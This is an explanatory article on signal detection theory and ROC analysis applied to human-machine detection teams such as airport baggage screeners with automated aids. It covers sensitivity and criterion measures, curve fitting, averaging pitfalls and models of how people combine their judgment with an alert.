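# Modelling and measuring the joint detection performance of human-machine teams with ROC analysis

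## Detection, errors and the ROC curve

A human-machine detection team consists of a person and an automated detector that judge the same event. In airport baggage screening, for example, security officers (screeners) look at X-ray images of cabin bags and decide whether a bag may hold a bomb or a weapon. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) describes how, in recent years, automated explosive detection has helped screeners by marking images that may show explosive material. Other examples are a radiologist with a diagnostic program and a driver with a collision warning. The automated detector, or aid, has two outputs, an alert ("signal present") and silence ("no signal").

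Suppose that tests have established how accurate the screener and the aid each are alone, and the task is to predict how accurate they will be together. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated that the pair often does little better than its more accurate member alone, and that a person who gives the aid the wrong weight can do worse with it than without it. Predicting which of these will happen requires measuring the ability to tell threats from harmless bags separately from the readiness to call a bag a threat. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on electronic signals in the 1940s and 1950s, provides a way to do this.

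### Signal, noise and the criterion

The theory sorts all cases into two kinds. In a signal case the thing of interest is present (a bomb in the bag), and in a noise case it is absent. A detector, human or automatic, answers "signal" or "no signal", so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Answer "signal" | Answer "no signal" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal case | hit | miss |
| Noise case | false alarm | correct rejection |

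The hit rate, H, is the share of signal cases that the detector calls "signal". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of noise cases that it calls "signal". H and F determine the other two rates, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

Errors occur because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either kind of eye, so even a careful doctor can't tell which it is from the pressure alone. The doctor has to choose a cutoff, say 30, and call every eye at or above it diseased. This cutoff is the criterion. For an aid, the evidence is typically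 a computed score and the criterion is a setting in the software. For a screener, the evidence may be an impression of how much a dark shape resembles a detonator, and the criterion is how strong that impression must be before the screener stops the bag.

Lowering the criterion detects more signals but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. As long as the overlap between the two distributions of evidence stays the same, changing the criterion cannot raise H and lower F at once.

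This is why the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of a detector. Metz (1979) points out in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* that if 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who declares everybody healthy is right 95% of the time. Metz also compares two hypothetical tests on the same 1,200 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Test A finds 140 of the ill patients and raises 100 false alarms. Test B finds 80 and raises 40 false alarms. Both are correct in 1,040 cases, or 87%, but a hospital would be unlikely to treat them as interchangeable, because test B misses twice as many ill patients.

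### Measuring sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory replaces the single percentage with two measures, one for how well the detector separates signal from noise and one for where its criterion lies. In the standard version, the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in noise cases and another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean, in signal cases. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula that recovers it from the two rates:

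d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a proportion p of the distribution lies, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the detector cannot tell signal from noise.

The position of the criterion has its own measure:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

This is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two means, again in standard deviations. At c = 0 the detector is unbiased. A positive c means a strict criterion and a leaning toward "no signal", and a negative c means a lenient one. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

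The likelihood ratio β also describes where the criterion lies. It is the height of the signal distribution at the criterion divided by the height of the noise distribution there, so it measures how many times more likely evidence at the criterion is under signal than under noise. With normal distributions of equal spread, ln β = c × d′, so an unbiased detector (c = 0) has β = 1. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, the noise mean is 0, the signal mean is 2 and the criterion is 0.5. The false-alarm rate is then 0.31 and the hit rate 0.93, which gives d′ = 2, c = −0.5 and β = 0.37.

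The formula for d′ gives about 1.8 for Metz's test A and 1.5 for his test B. Test A is therefore more sensitive, a difference the equal percentages did not show. This conclusion assumes normal distributions with equal spread. If that assumption fails, d′ changes with the criterion, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the assumption cannot be checked from a single pair of rates.

### The ROC curve

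A detector with a fixed sensitivity can reach many different pairs of F and H, depending on its criterion. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, is the set of all of them. Take a detector with d′ = 1, and measure the criterion from the midpoint, so that the noise mean lies at −0.5 and the signal mean at +0.5. Four settings of the criterion give the following rates:

| Criterion c | β | False-alarm rate F | Hit rate H |
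|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The second row is easy to check by hand. A criterion of 0.5 equals the signal mean, so half of the signal cases exceed it. It is also one standard deviation above the noise mean, so about 16% of the normally distributed noise cases exceed it.

The curve plots H on the vertical axis against F on the horizontal axis, both running from 0 to 1. It starts in the lower left corner, where the criterion is so strict that the detector never answers "signal". As the criterion drops, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the early "signal" answers are mostly hits. It then bends through the four points of the table and flattens toward the upper right corner, where the detector calls everything a signal. The curve for a detector that guesses is the straight diagonal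 between these two corners. Greater sensitivity moves the curve up and to the left, toward the point with no false alarms and no misses.

The area under the curve is a common summary of its height. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, and equals the proportion of times the detector would correctly pick the signal case when shown one signal case and one noise case. For d′ = 1, the area is about 0.76.

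An ROC curve shows whether two detectors differ in accuracy or only in where they set their criteria. Swets and colleagues ask whether either of two thresholds for reading mammograms is more accurate than the other. The first gives a false-alarm rate of 0.20 and a hit rate of 0.80. The second gives 0.50 and 0.95, which means 15 more cancers found in every 100 present and 30 more false alarms in every 100 healthy women. Under the normal model, d′ is 1.68 for the first and 1.64 for the second, so both lie on practically the same curve and the choice between them is one of criterion, not accuracy.

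### Where the criterion should lie

The best criterion depends on how common signals are and on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of all cases that are signal cases. The average cost per case is then

p × (cost of a miss) × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) × F

Now imagine lowering the criterion by a very small step. The hit rate grows by a thin slice of the signal distribution, and the false-alarm rate grows by an equally thin slice of the noise distribution. Lowering the criterion pays as long as the saving on misses exceeds the extra expense of false alarms. It stops paying at the point where the two are equal, and there the ratio of the heights of the slices is

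β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)]

This is the optimal criterion, stated as a likelihood ratio. If correct answers also have benefits, the benefit of a correct rejection adds to the cost of a false alarm, and the benefit of a hit adds to the cost of a miss. Swets and colleagues credit the result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954.

The same quantity is the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen point. The slope is the rise in H divided by the rise in F for one small step of the criterion, and those two rises are the two slices just described. The National Academies derive this result by setting the derivative of the total burden of errors to zero. It also follows from geometry. All points in the ROC graph with the same average burden of errors lie on a straight line with slope β*, and lines further up and to the left mean a lower burden. A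 detector does best at the point where its curve just touches the lowest-burden line it can reach, and a smooth curve has the same slope as the line at that point.

If signals and noise are equally common and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, β* is ½, a lenient criterion. If the two errors are equally bad and one case in three is a signal, β* is 2. The detector with d′ = 1 should then place its criterion at c = 0.69, where it catches 42% of signals with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

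### What rare signals do to an alert

At an airport, signals are far rarer than one in three. Suppose that 1% of bags held a threat, which is still far more than at a real checkpoint, and that an aid with d′ = 1 used the unbiased criterion. Of 10,000 bags, 100 would hold a threat, and the aid would flag 69 of them. It would also flag about 3,050 of the 9,900 harmless bags, so only about 2% of its roughly 3,120 alerts would be correct.

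This share of correct alerts is the positive predictive value:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The ROC curve does not depend on prevalence, because H and F each refer to only one kind of case. Metz cautions that it can depend on the mix of easy and hard signals, so a curve measured with obvious guns may not hold for dismantled bombs. The positive predictive value, however, depends heavily on prevalence. At 1% prevalence, half of the alerts are correct only if the hit rate is 99 times the false-alarm rate. A stricter criterion helps only a little. At c = 1, about 4% of the alerts from the aid in the example are correct, and it now misses 69 of the 100 threats. Even with a very good unbiased aid (d′ = 3), only about one alert in eight would be correct.

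Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested airport screeners with simulated aids of varying quality. When the aid had a false-alarm rate of 20% and a positive predictive value of 0.3, the screeners ignored about half of its correct alerts on difficult targets. Those two figures are possible together only if at least about 8% of the bags contain a target. Real threats are very rare at checkpoints, so an aid with the same hit and false-alarm rates would have a far lower predictive value there.

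Low prevalence also shifts the screener's own criterion. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners become less inclined to report a threat and detect fewer as a result. Many airports therefore project stored pictures of threats onto the X-ray images of real bags, which makes targets more frequent and gives screeners regular feedback.

The formula for β* shows that the screeners' shift is not foolish in itself. At 1% prevalence, if both errors are equally bad, the optimal β is 99. A detector with d′ = 1 would then do best by almost never answering "signal", and would catch about two threats in 100,000. A more lenient criterion is justified only because missing a bomb is so much worse than a false alarm. The unbiased criterion is optimal at this prevalence only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

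### Two detectors on one case

When a person and an aid judge the same bag, their judgments can combine in two basic ways. In a tandem arrangement, the aid judges first, and the person decides after seeing both its output and the evidence, as when a screener looks at an X-ray image that the aid has already marked. In a parallel arrangement, each reaches a verdict without knowing the other's, and a separate rule merges the verdicts, for instance "stop the bag if either answers 'signal'". Meyer and Kuchar cite a 1992 result by Papastavrou and Athans that a tandem arrangement is always at least as good as a parallel one if every member makes the best use of its information.

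How much a second detector can add depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. The usual assumption is conditional independence, meaning that once the true state is fixed, the person's evidence and the aid's evidence are unrelated. Among bags with a threat, for example, whether the aid was silent does not help predict how suspicious the image will look to the screener, and the same holds among harmless bags. Over all bags together, their verdicts will still tend to agree because both respond to real threats.

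If the screener and the aid each miss 31% of threats and conditional independence holds, both miss about 10% of threats. If they tend to miss the same well-hidden bombs, that figure can be as high as 31%, at which point the aid catches none of the threats that the screener misses. Meyer and Kuchar expect some overlap of this kind to be common in practice, since a person and an aid often receive correlated information. The team ROC curve, which gives the best pairs of F and H that person and aid can reach together, is therefore likely to be too optimistic when it is calculated under conditional independence.

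## How the curves of a person and of a team are measured

Testing a prediction about a team requires measuring the curves of the aid, the person and the team. The aid is the easiest to measure because its evidence is a computed score. An analyst can get its whole curve by running it once on a set of bags with known contents and counting the hits and false alarms that each possible criterion would have produced.

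When a screener answers only "signal" or "no signal", each answer shows whether the impression exceeded the criterion, but not by how much. A block of trials therefore gives one false-alarm rate and one hit rate, which together define a single point. Many ROC curves of different shapes pass through that point. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) explain in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* that calculating d′ from one point assumes the curve for signal and noise distributions with equal spread.

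### Collecting more points from a person

An experimenter can get more points on the ROC curve by making the person change their criterion between blocks of trials. The experimenter can pay more for hits in one block and fine false alarms more heavily in the next, change the share of bags that contain a target, or ask for more or less caution. Each point then comes from real decisions but needs its own block.

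Sterchi and colleagues used instructions to change how readily 31 professional screeners cleared a bag. The screeners inspected 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. In some blocks they worked as they would at a checkpoint, and in the others they were told to clear a bag only if they could recognize every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners barely changed their answers, and the researchers excluded them. Among the rest, the stricter instruction raised the hit rate for items familiar from training from 0.79 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 0.09 to 0.25. These screeners also took longer on the harmless bags they cleared, 11.2 seconds instead of 6.8. This is a concern with the method because someone who searches longer may also become more sensitive. Eye tracking gave no sign of a better search, since the screeners' gaze landed on about the same share of targets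 under both instructions.

The other way is to ask the person how confident they are in each answer. Each level of confidence then serves as a criterion, and a scale with r levels gives r − 1 points on the curve from a single block of trials. Tan and Pizlo (2005), in *Rating Experiment*, work through a textbook example on memory. People saw words they had studied earlier (the signal) mixed with new words (the noise), and answered "old" or "new" with a confidence from 1 to 3.

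| Answer | Old words | New words | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "old", 3 | 49 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| "old", 2 | 94 | 37 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| "old", 1 | 75 | 45 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| "new", 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| "new", 2 | 75 | 113 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| "new", 3 | 22 | 113 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Total | 375 | 376 | | | |

The rates are cumulative, starting from the top row. Under the strictest criterion, only a fully confident "old" counts as "signal", which gives 49 hits out of 375 and 8 false alarms out of 376. The next criterion also includes the second row, which brings the totals to 143 hits and 45 false alarms. Including the last row gives no information, because every answer then counts as "signal" and both rates equal 1.

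Ratings are quick to collect, but using them assumes that confidence and decision draw on the same evidence. People also use the scales differently. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, Adler and Schuckers asked 21 office workers whether two photographs showed the same person, on a five-step scale from "Same" to "Different". They computed curves from these answers in the same way as from the match scores of face-recognition programs. Some participants almost never chose the most confident "Same", and some chose "Not sure" where others would have put "Probably Different". Pooling the raw ratings of several people therefore mixes different criteria, so each person needs a separate curve.

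A rating scale can also change the task. In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) object to a study that had radiologists score lung nodules on a 100-point scale, when in practice they report only whether a nodule is present.

### Fitting a curve to the points

With the points in hand, the usual next step is to plot z(H) against z(F). If both distributions of evidence are normal, the points fall on a straight line:

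z(H) = a + s × z(F)

This is the binormal model. The slope s is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. When the two are equal, s is 1 and the intercept a is d′. In the memory example the slope is about 1.05, so d′ hardly changes from row to row.

Programs fit the line by maximum likelihood, finding the intercept, slope and criteria that make the observed counts most probable. Ordinary regression is unsuitable because it treats z(F) as exact, while both rates contain sampling error.

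The area under the fitted curve is

A = Φ(a / √(1 + s²))

where Φ turns a z-score back into a proportion. For the memory data it is about 0.75. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.73, which is slightly too low because the true curve bulges above each line.

In baggage screening, the slope is well below 1. In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues collected confidence ratings from 124 screeners and found a mean slope of 0.54, so the evidence from bags with a threat varied almost twice as much as that from harmless bags, probably because some prohibited items are much easier to recognize than others. With a slope this low, d′ drops whenever the criterion becomes more lenient. In the experiment with instructions, it fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for new ones, which looks like a loss of ability.

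A measure that allows for unequal spread avoids this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

With s = 0.6, d_a for familiar items was 2.03 under the normal instruction and 2.08 under the lenient one. Neither this difference nor the one for new items was statistically significant. When only one point per person is available, the researchers advise calculating d_a with both s = 0.5 and s = 1 (where d_a equals d′). A conclusion that holds for both values probably does not depend on the slope.

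When s is below 1, the curve fitted by the binormal model crosses the diagonal near the upper right corner, which would mean that a very lenient person does worse than guessing. *Binormal model*, an online textbook chapter, treats this crossing as an artifact that newer fitting methods avoid. The crossing matters mostly when sensitivity is low.

Observed rates of exactly 0 or 1 are a more common problem, since their z-scores are infinite. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to both the number of signal cases and the number of noise cases. Suppose a screener catches 50 of 64 threats and stops none of 64 harmless bags. The corrected rates are 0.78 and 0.008, and d′ is 3.2. If the same screener had cleared 640 harmless bags without a false alarm, d′ would be 3.9, so the corrected value depends partly on how many bags the experimenter showed.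 Another common correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. Stanislaw and Todorov cite evidence that this correction may work less well than the log-linear one.

### Why averaging people understates them

Many studies test several people and report their mean hit rate and mean false-alarm rate. Suppose two screeners both have d′ = 1, but one has a criterion of 0.5 and the other −0.5. The cautious screener has a false-alarm rate of 0.16 and a hit rate of 0.50, and the lenient one has a false-alarm rate of 0.50 and a hit rate of 0.84. The mean rates are 0.33 and 0.67, which give a d′ of 0.88 instead of 1. On the screeners' shared curve, a false-alarm rate of 0.33 corresponds to a hit rate of 0.71.

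The mean falls short because the ROC curve is concave: a straight line between two of its points runs below it, and the mean of the two points lies on that line. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) give the general form. If every person's hit rate is the same concave function f of that person's false-alarm rate, Jensen's inequality states that

mean of f(F) ≤ f(mean of F)

and the two sides are equal only if everyone has the same false-alarm rate or the curve is straight over the range in question.

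The error becomes serious when the mean human point is compared with a machine's full curve. An aid with d′ = 1 would appear to beat the two screeners, although all three are equally good. A mean point below the machine's curve may therefore arise because the machine has better information, or only because the people weigh misses against false alarms differently from one another.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review in which at least 70% of the papers comparing people with AI relied on such averages. They reanalyzed a well-known study of skin cancer, in which the mean point of 22 dermatologists lay below the curve of a neural network. They used a method from meta-analysis to fit one summary curve to the dermatologists' individual points. The area under this curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the network. I don't think this proves that the dermatologists were better, because the reanalysis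 used points read off a published graph and the area depends on the shape of the curve in regions where there were no dermatologists' points.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, point out that joining the best human points to the corners of the ROC graph with straight lines also understates human performance, because doctors rarely work at extreme criteria and so leave those regions nearly empty. They prefer to find the single operating point that is best for a given β*, the slope determined by prevalence and costs. In their worked example on diabetic eye disease, one of the human specialists does best when β* is between 0.31 and 4.33, and a computer model does best outside that range.

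### When one person's criterion moves

The same arithmetic applies to one person whose criterion changes from case to case. Suppose a screener with d′ = 1 uses a criterion of +0.807 on half the bags and −0.807 on the other half, regardless of what is in them.

| Criterion | F | H | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.807 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| −0.807 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Both, pooled | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

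The screener separates threats from harmless bags equally well throughout, but the measured d′ is about 0.73. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in simulations where the criterion drifts slowly (*A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*).

An aid is supposed to move the person's criterion, so this effect bears directly on teams. The values ±0.807 are in fact the best criteria for this screener when an unbiased aid with d′ = 1 assists, signals and noise are equally common, the two errors are equally bad and conditional independence holds. The screener should use the lenient criterion after an alert and the strict one after silence. The rates of the team are then weighted averages, as Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out for the hit rate:

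H(team) = H(aid) × H(after alert) + [1 − H(aid)] × H(after silence)

F(team) = F(aid) × F(after alert) + [1 − F(aid)] × F(after silence)

The aid has a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, so the team reaches a hit rate of 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26. Its d′ is 1.30. Shifts that follow the aid's verdicts raise d′, whereas the same shifts lowered it to 0.73 when they were unrelated to the truth.

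### The pooled curve and the separate curves

These team rates pool all cases, and a curve built from them measures how well the person and the aid perform together. An analyst can also sort the cases by the aid's output and plot one curve for the person after alerts and another after silence. However, only the pooled rates capture the benefit of using different criteria after alerts and after silence. In the example, both separate points have a d′ of exactly 1, the screener's unaided value, so on their own they show no benefit from the aid.

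The separate curves are useful instead for finding out whether an alert changes the person's sensitivity as well as the criterion. Meyer and Kuchar mention early data that suggest it may. But d′ can differ between the two sets of cases even when sensitivity has not changed. On a curve with a = 1.5 and s = 0.6, d′ is 2.16 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 1.77 at 0.25, so a screener who merely becomes more lenient after alerts will seem less sensitive after them. Confidence ratings in both sets of cases would reveal that only the criterion had changed.

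The mix of cases can also differ between bags with and without an alert. If the aid tends to miss well-hidden bombs, the threats in bags without an alert are harder for the screener to detect too. Researchers can check this by grouping the same screener's unaided answers to the same bags according to whether the aid would have given an alert. If the difference appears there as well, the alerts did not cause it.

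A difference in bias also doesn't prove that the person moved a criterion. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy of tending to agree with the aid produces such a difference. If the screener keeps an unbiased criterion and settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin, the measured criterion is −0.71 after alerts and +0.71 after silence. In this case the strategy can be detected from the separate d′ values, because both fall to 0.62 while the pooled d′ is 1.00.

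### What effective sensitivity means

A team's effective sensitivity, d′eff, is z(H) − z(F), where H and F are its pooled hit and false-alarm rates. It equals the d′ of a single detector that has normal distributions of equal spread and the same two rates. If the team's ROC curve differs in shape from such a detector's, d′eff varies along the curve.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an arrangement for mammography in which an AI system with a fixed threshold clears some patients and the radiologist reads only the remaining images. The joint false-alarm rate can never exceed that of the AI alone, so the team's curve stops partway across the graph.

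Suppose the person in the earlier example judged only the cases that the aid flagged. If the person confirmed every alert, the team would have a hit rate of 0.69, a false-alarm rate of 0.31 and a d′eff of 1.00. If the person judged the flagged cases with an unbiased criterion, the rates would be 0.48 and 0.10, and d′eff would be 1.25. Both points lie on the same team curve. d′eff is therefore easiest to compare between teams when their false-alarm rates are similar, and a study should report the hit and false-alarm rates alongside it. Mastrianni and colleagues instead use the area under the joint curve, measured over the part of the graph that the curve covers.

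### What a fair test requires

To measure what an aid adds, an experimenter needs both unaided and aided blocks from the same person. People differ in sensitivity, and those differences could look like an effect of the aid if one group used it and another did not. The unaided block is also used to predict team performance. Bartlett and McCarley calculate the expected team performance separately for each participant, from that participant's unaided d′ and the d′ of the aid.

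The blocks should have the same prevalence and payoffs, and equally difficult cases. Their order should vary between participants, because people improve with practice. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) plotted the results of people searching images, with and without the help of a neural network, against the network's own curve. Once the learning effects of session order were removed, only the observers with high sensitivity outperformed the network. The low-sensitivity group did not, even with the network's help. The human points were averages, so part of that group's shortfall may come from the averaging error.

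Separate curves also require many more trials than a pooled one. In a test with 64 threats and 64 harmless bags, an unbiased aid with d′ = 1 would give no alarm for only about 20 of the threats. If the screener's true hit rate without an alarm were 0.38, an estimate from those 20 bags would have a standard error of about 0.11.

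## From combining two verdicts to shifting a criterion, 1964 to 1985

The earliest predictions of two detectors' joint accuracy required only the hit rate and false-alarm rate of each. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, name Pollack and Madans as the first to study the performance of human-machine teams, in *On the Performance of a Combination of Detectors* (1964). Part of that work concerned fixed rules for combining two yes-or-no verdicts. By 1985, theorists were modelling an operator who hears an alarm and can also look at the evidence, as most people who work with an aid can.

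### Merging two verdicts

These rules apply to a parallel arrangement. Under the "both" rule, the team stops a bag only if the screener and the aid both answer "signal". If conditional independence holds, the probability that both do so is the product of the separate probabilities:

H(both) = H₁ × H₂

F(both) = F₁ × F₂

Under the "either" rule, one "signal" is enough. The team then lets a bag pass only if both members answer "no signal", so the products apply to those answers instead:

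H(either) = 1 − (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂)

F(either) = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂)

The table shows the results of both rules for two unbiased detectors with d′ = 1. The last column is for the case where half the bags contain a threat, and the last row is for a better method introduced later.

| | F | H | d′eff | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 69% |
| "Both" rule | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.25 | 69% |
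| "Either" rule | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 69% |
| Pooled evidence, unbiased criterion | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.41 | 76% |

Each rule raises the effective sensitivity (d′) from 1.00 to 1.25 but leaves the share of correct answers unchanged. When the two detectors agree, the team gives the same answer as each would alone. When they disagree, their verdicts cancel out because the detectors are equally good and unbiased, so the team is right half the time under each rule. Adding the second detector therefore only exchanges one kind of error for the other. An unbiased detector with d′ = 1.25 would be right 73% of the time, but the "both" rule makes the team very strict (c = 0.68) and the "either" rule makes it equally lenient.

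The team can get those four percentage points by changing its members' criteria. If both detectors lower their criterion to −0.5, each has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, and would be right only 67% of the time alone. Under the "both" rule, however, the team has a hit rate of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, and is right 73% of the time. So even in this simple arrangement, a detector needs a different criterion in a team than it does alone.

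When two detectors differ in sensitivity, combining their verdicts can make the team less sensitive than its better member. If one unbiased detector has d′ = 2 and the other d′ = 1, both rules give the team a d′eff of 1.86. The rules count the two verdicts equally, although the more sensitive detector's verdict deserves more weight.

### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

Meyer and Kuchar also credit Pollack and Madans with the ceiling on what two detectors can achieve when both keep their evidence in continuous form:

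d′(max) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The formula follows from the likelihood ratio. Measure each detector's evidence x from the midpoint between its noise and signal means. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then d′ × x. This is the earlier relation ln β = c × d′, applied to a piece of evidence instead of a criterion. If conditional independence holds, the two likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up:

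ln(likelihood ratio of the pair) = d′₁x₁ + d′₂x₂

This sum has a mean of ½(d′₁² + d′₂²) in signal cases and −½(d′₁² + d′₂²) in noise cases, so the means are d′₁² + d′₂² apart. Dividing this distance by the sum's standard deviation, √(d′₁² + d′₂²), gives the formula. For two detectors with d′ = 1, the ceiling is √2, or about 1.41.

A team does best when it weights each detector in proportion to its d′. Bartlett and McCarley compare this with equal weighting, which gives a sensitivity of (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2. The two methods perform equally well when the members are equally sensitive. With d′ values of 1 and 3, however, equal weighting gives 2.83, which is below both the ceiling of 3.16 and the better detector's own d′ of 3.

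A verdict discards the strength of the evidence. When an unbiased aid with d′ = 1 answers "signal", that answer is 0.69/0.31 = 2.24 times as likely for a bag with a threat as for a harmless one, whether the score barely passed the criterion or far exceeded it. Suppose the aid's score for one bag is 1.5 above the midpoint and the screener's impression is 0.2 below it. Together, the two are 3.7 times as likely if the bag holds a threat. For another bag, the aid's score is 0.2 above the midpoint and the screener's impression is 1.5 below it, which is 3.7 times as likely if the bag is harmless. In both cases the aid answers "signal" and the screener "no signal". The "both" rule therefore passes both bags, the "either" rule stops both, and any other rule that uses only the verdicts must also treat them alike.

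The ceiling predicts people's actual performance poorly. According to Bartlett and McCarley, Pollack and Madans found that people working with an automated aid were less sensitive than even the "both" and "either" rules predict.

### Early experiments with a cue

In the 1970s, psychologists began to test people who received a fallible cue and made the final decision themselves. Meyer and Kuchar describe two of these studies. In Ingleby's *Further Studies of the Human Observer as Statistical Decision Maker* (1974), participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether the sound was likely to have occurred. Across three experiments, Ingleby varied how easy the sound was to hear, how valid the cue was and the cue's criterion. In present-day terms, these are the person's sensitivity, the aid's sensitivity and the aid's threshold.

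The participants used different criteria depending on the cue, but the criteria differed by clearly less than they should have, so the participants gave the cue too little weight. The exception was a condition with a highly valid cue, where they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and relied more on the cue, even though the sound alone was still the better source. This exception is hard to explain with any theory in which the aid only moves the person's criterion, because someone who listens less closely also loses sensitivity.

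In Murrell's *Combination of Evidence in a Probabilistic Visual Search and Detection Task* (1977), participants saw 16 lines in four groups of four and had to detect whether one line was longer than the rest. Some cues indicated only that a long line might be present somewhere, while others pointed to the group that supposedly contained it. Murrell also varied the cue's diagnostic value and criterion. Participants again shifted their own criterion in the right direction but by too little.

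Murrell's participants benefited from the cue only when it pointed to a group of lines. This is probably because such a cue changes the probability that a long line is present and also improves the person's own evidence by narrowing the search from 16 lines to four. The general cue changed only the probability. This result is discouraging for predicting how an alarm will help, because a plain alarm resembles the general cue.

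Saying that people shift "too little" requires a standard for how far they should shift. Murrell's analysis supplied part of that standard by showing that the best difference between the two criteria, measured in ln β, depends only on how diagnostic the cue is, not on the person's own sensitivity or the penalties for errors.

### An operator who sees the alarm and the data

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms. In these workplaces, an automatic subsystem compares the current state of the process with preprogrammed expectations of what is normal. When it gives an alarm, the human operator may examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and take action. Sorkin and Woods call this role "alerted monitor".

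Their model differs from the merging of verdicts in three ways. First, the arrangement is tandem instead of parallel. Second, the operator has access to data about the same process, and the model treats person and alarm as two noisy channels whose errors may be partly correlated. Elvers and Elrif (1997) later tested the effect of this correlation experimentally in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. Third, the operator has a monitoring strategy, such as looking at the data only after an alarm. A team using the same alarm can therefore perform well in one control room and poorly in another.

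The model did not specify how an operator should use the alarm's output when judging the data. Robinson and Sorkin answered this question the same year in *A Contingent Criterion Model of Computer Assisted Detection*. Bartlett and McCarley describe the contingent criterion model as the most common account of how people use binary aids.

### The contingent criterion model

The model assumes that an alert changes only how much evidence the person should require, not the evidence itself. The calculation begins with the odds that a signal is present, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a signal before anyone has looked.

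When the aid gives its output, Bayes' theorem updates the odds. They are multiplied by the ratio of how often that output occurs in signal cases to how often it occurs in noise cases:

odds after an alert = [p / (1 − p)] × [H(aid) / F(aid)]

odds after silence = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − H(aid)) / (1 − F(aid))]

The person then treats the new odds as the starting odds for their own judgment and inserts them into the formula for the optimal criterion. Let U be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The two criteria are

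β*(alert) = U × [(1 − p) / p] × [F(aid) / H(aid)]

β*(silence) = U × [(1 − p) / p] × [(1 − F(aid)) / (1 − H(aid))]

Dividing ln β* by the person's d′ gives the criterion's position on the evidence scale. The person looks at the bag and answers "signal" if their impression exceeds whichever criterion applies.

Meyer and Kuchar work through an example in which the person and the aid both have d′ = 1, the aid's criterion is −0.3, and a false alarm counts half as much as a miss. If signals and noise are equally common, an unaided person should use β* = 0.5, which puts the criterion at ln 0.5 = −0.693. The aid has a hit rate of 0.79 and a false-alarm rate of 0.42, so an alert multiplies the odds of a signal by 1.87 and silence multiplies them by 0.37.

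| | Probability of a signal | β* | Person's criterion | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| After an alert | 0.65 | 0.27 | −1.321 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| After silence | 0.27 | 1.37 | 0.313 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Team, all cases | | | | 0.45 | 0.88 |

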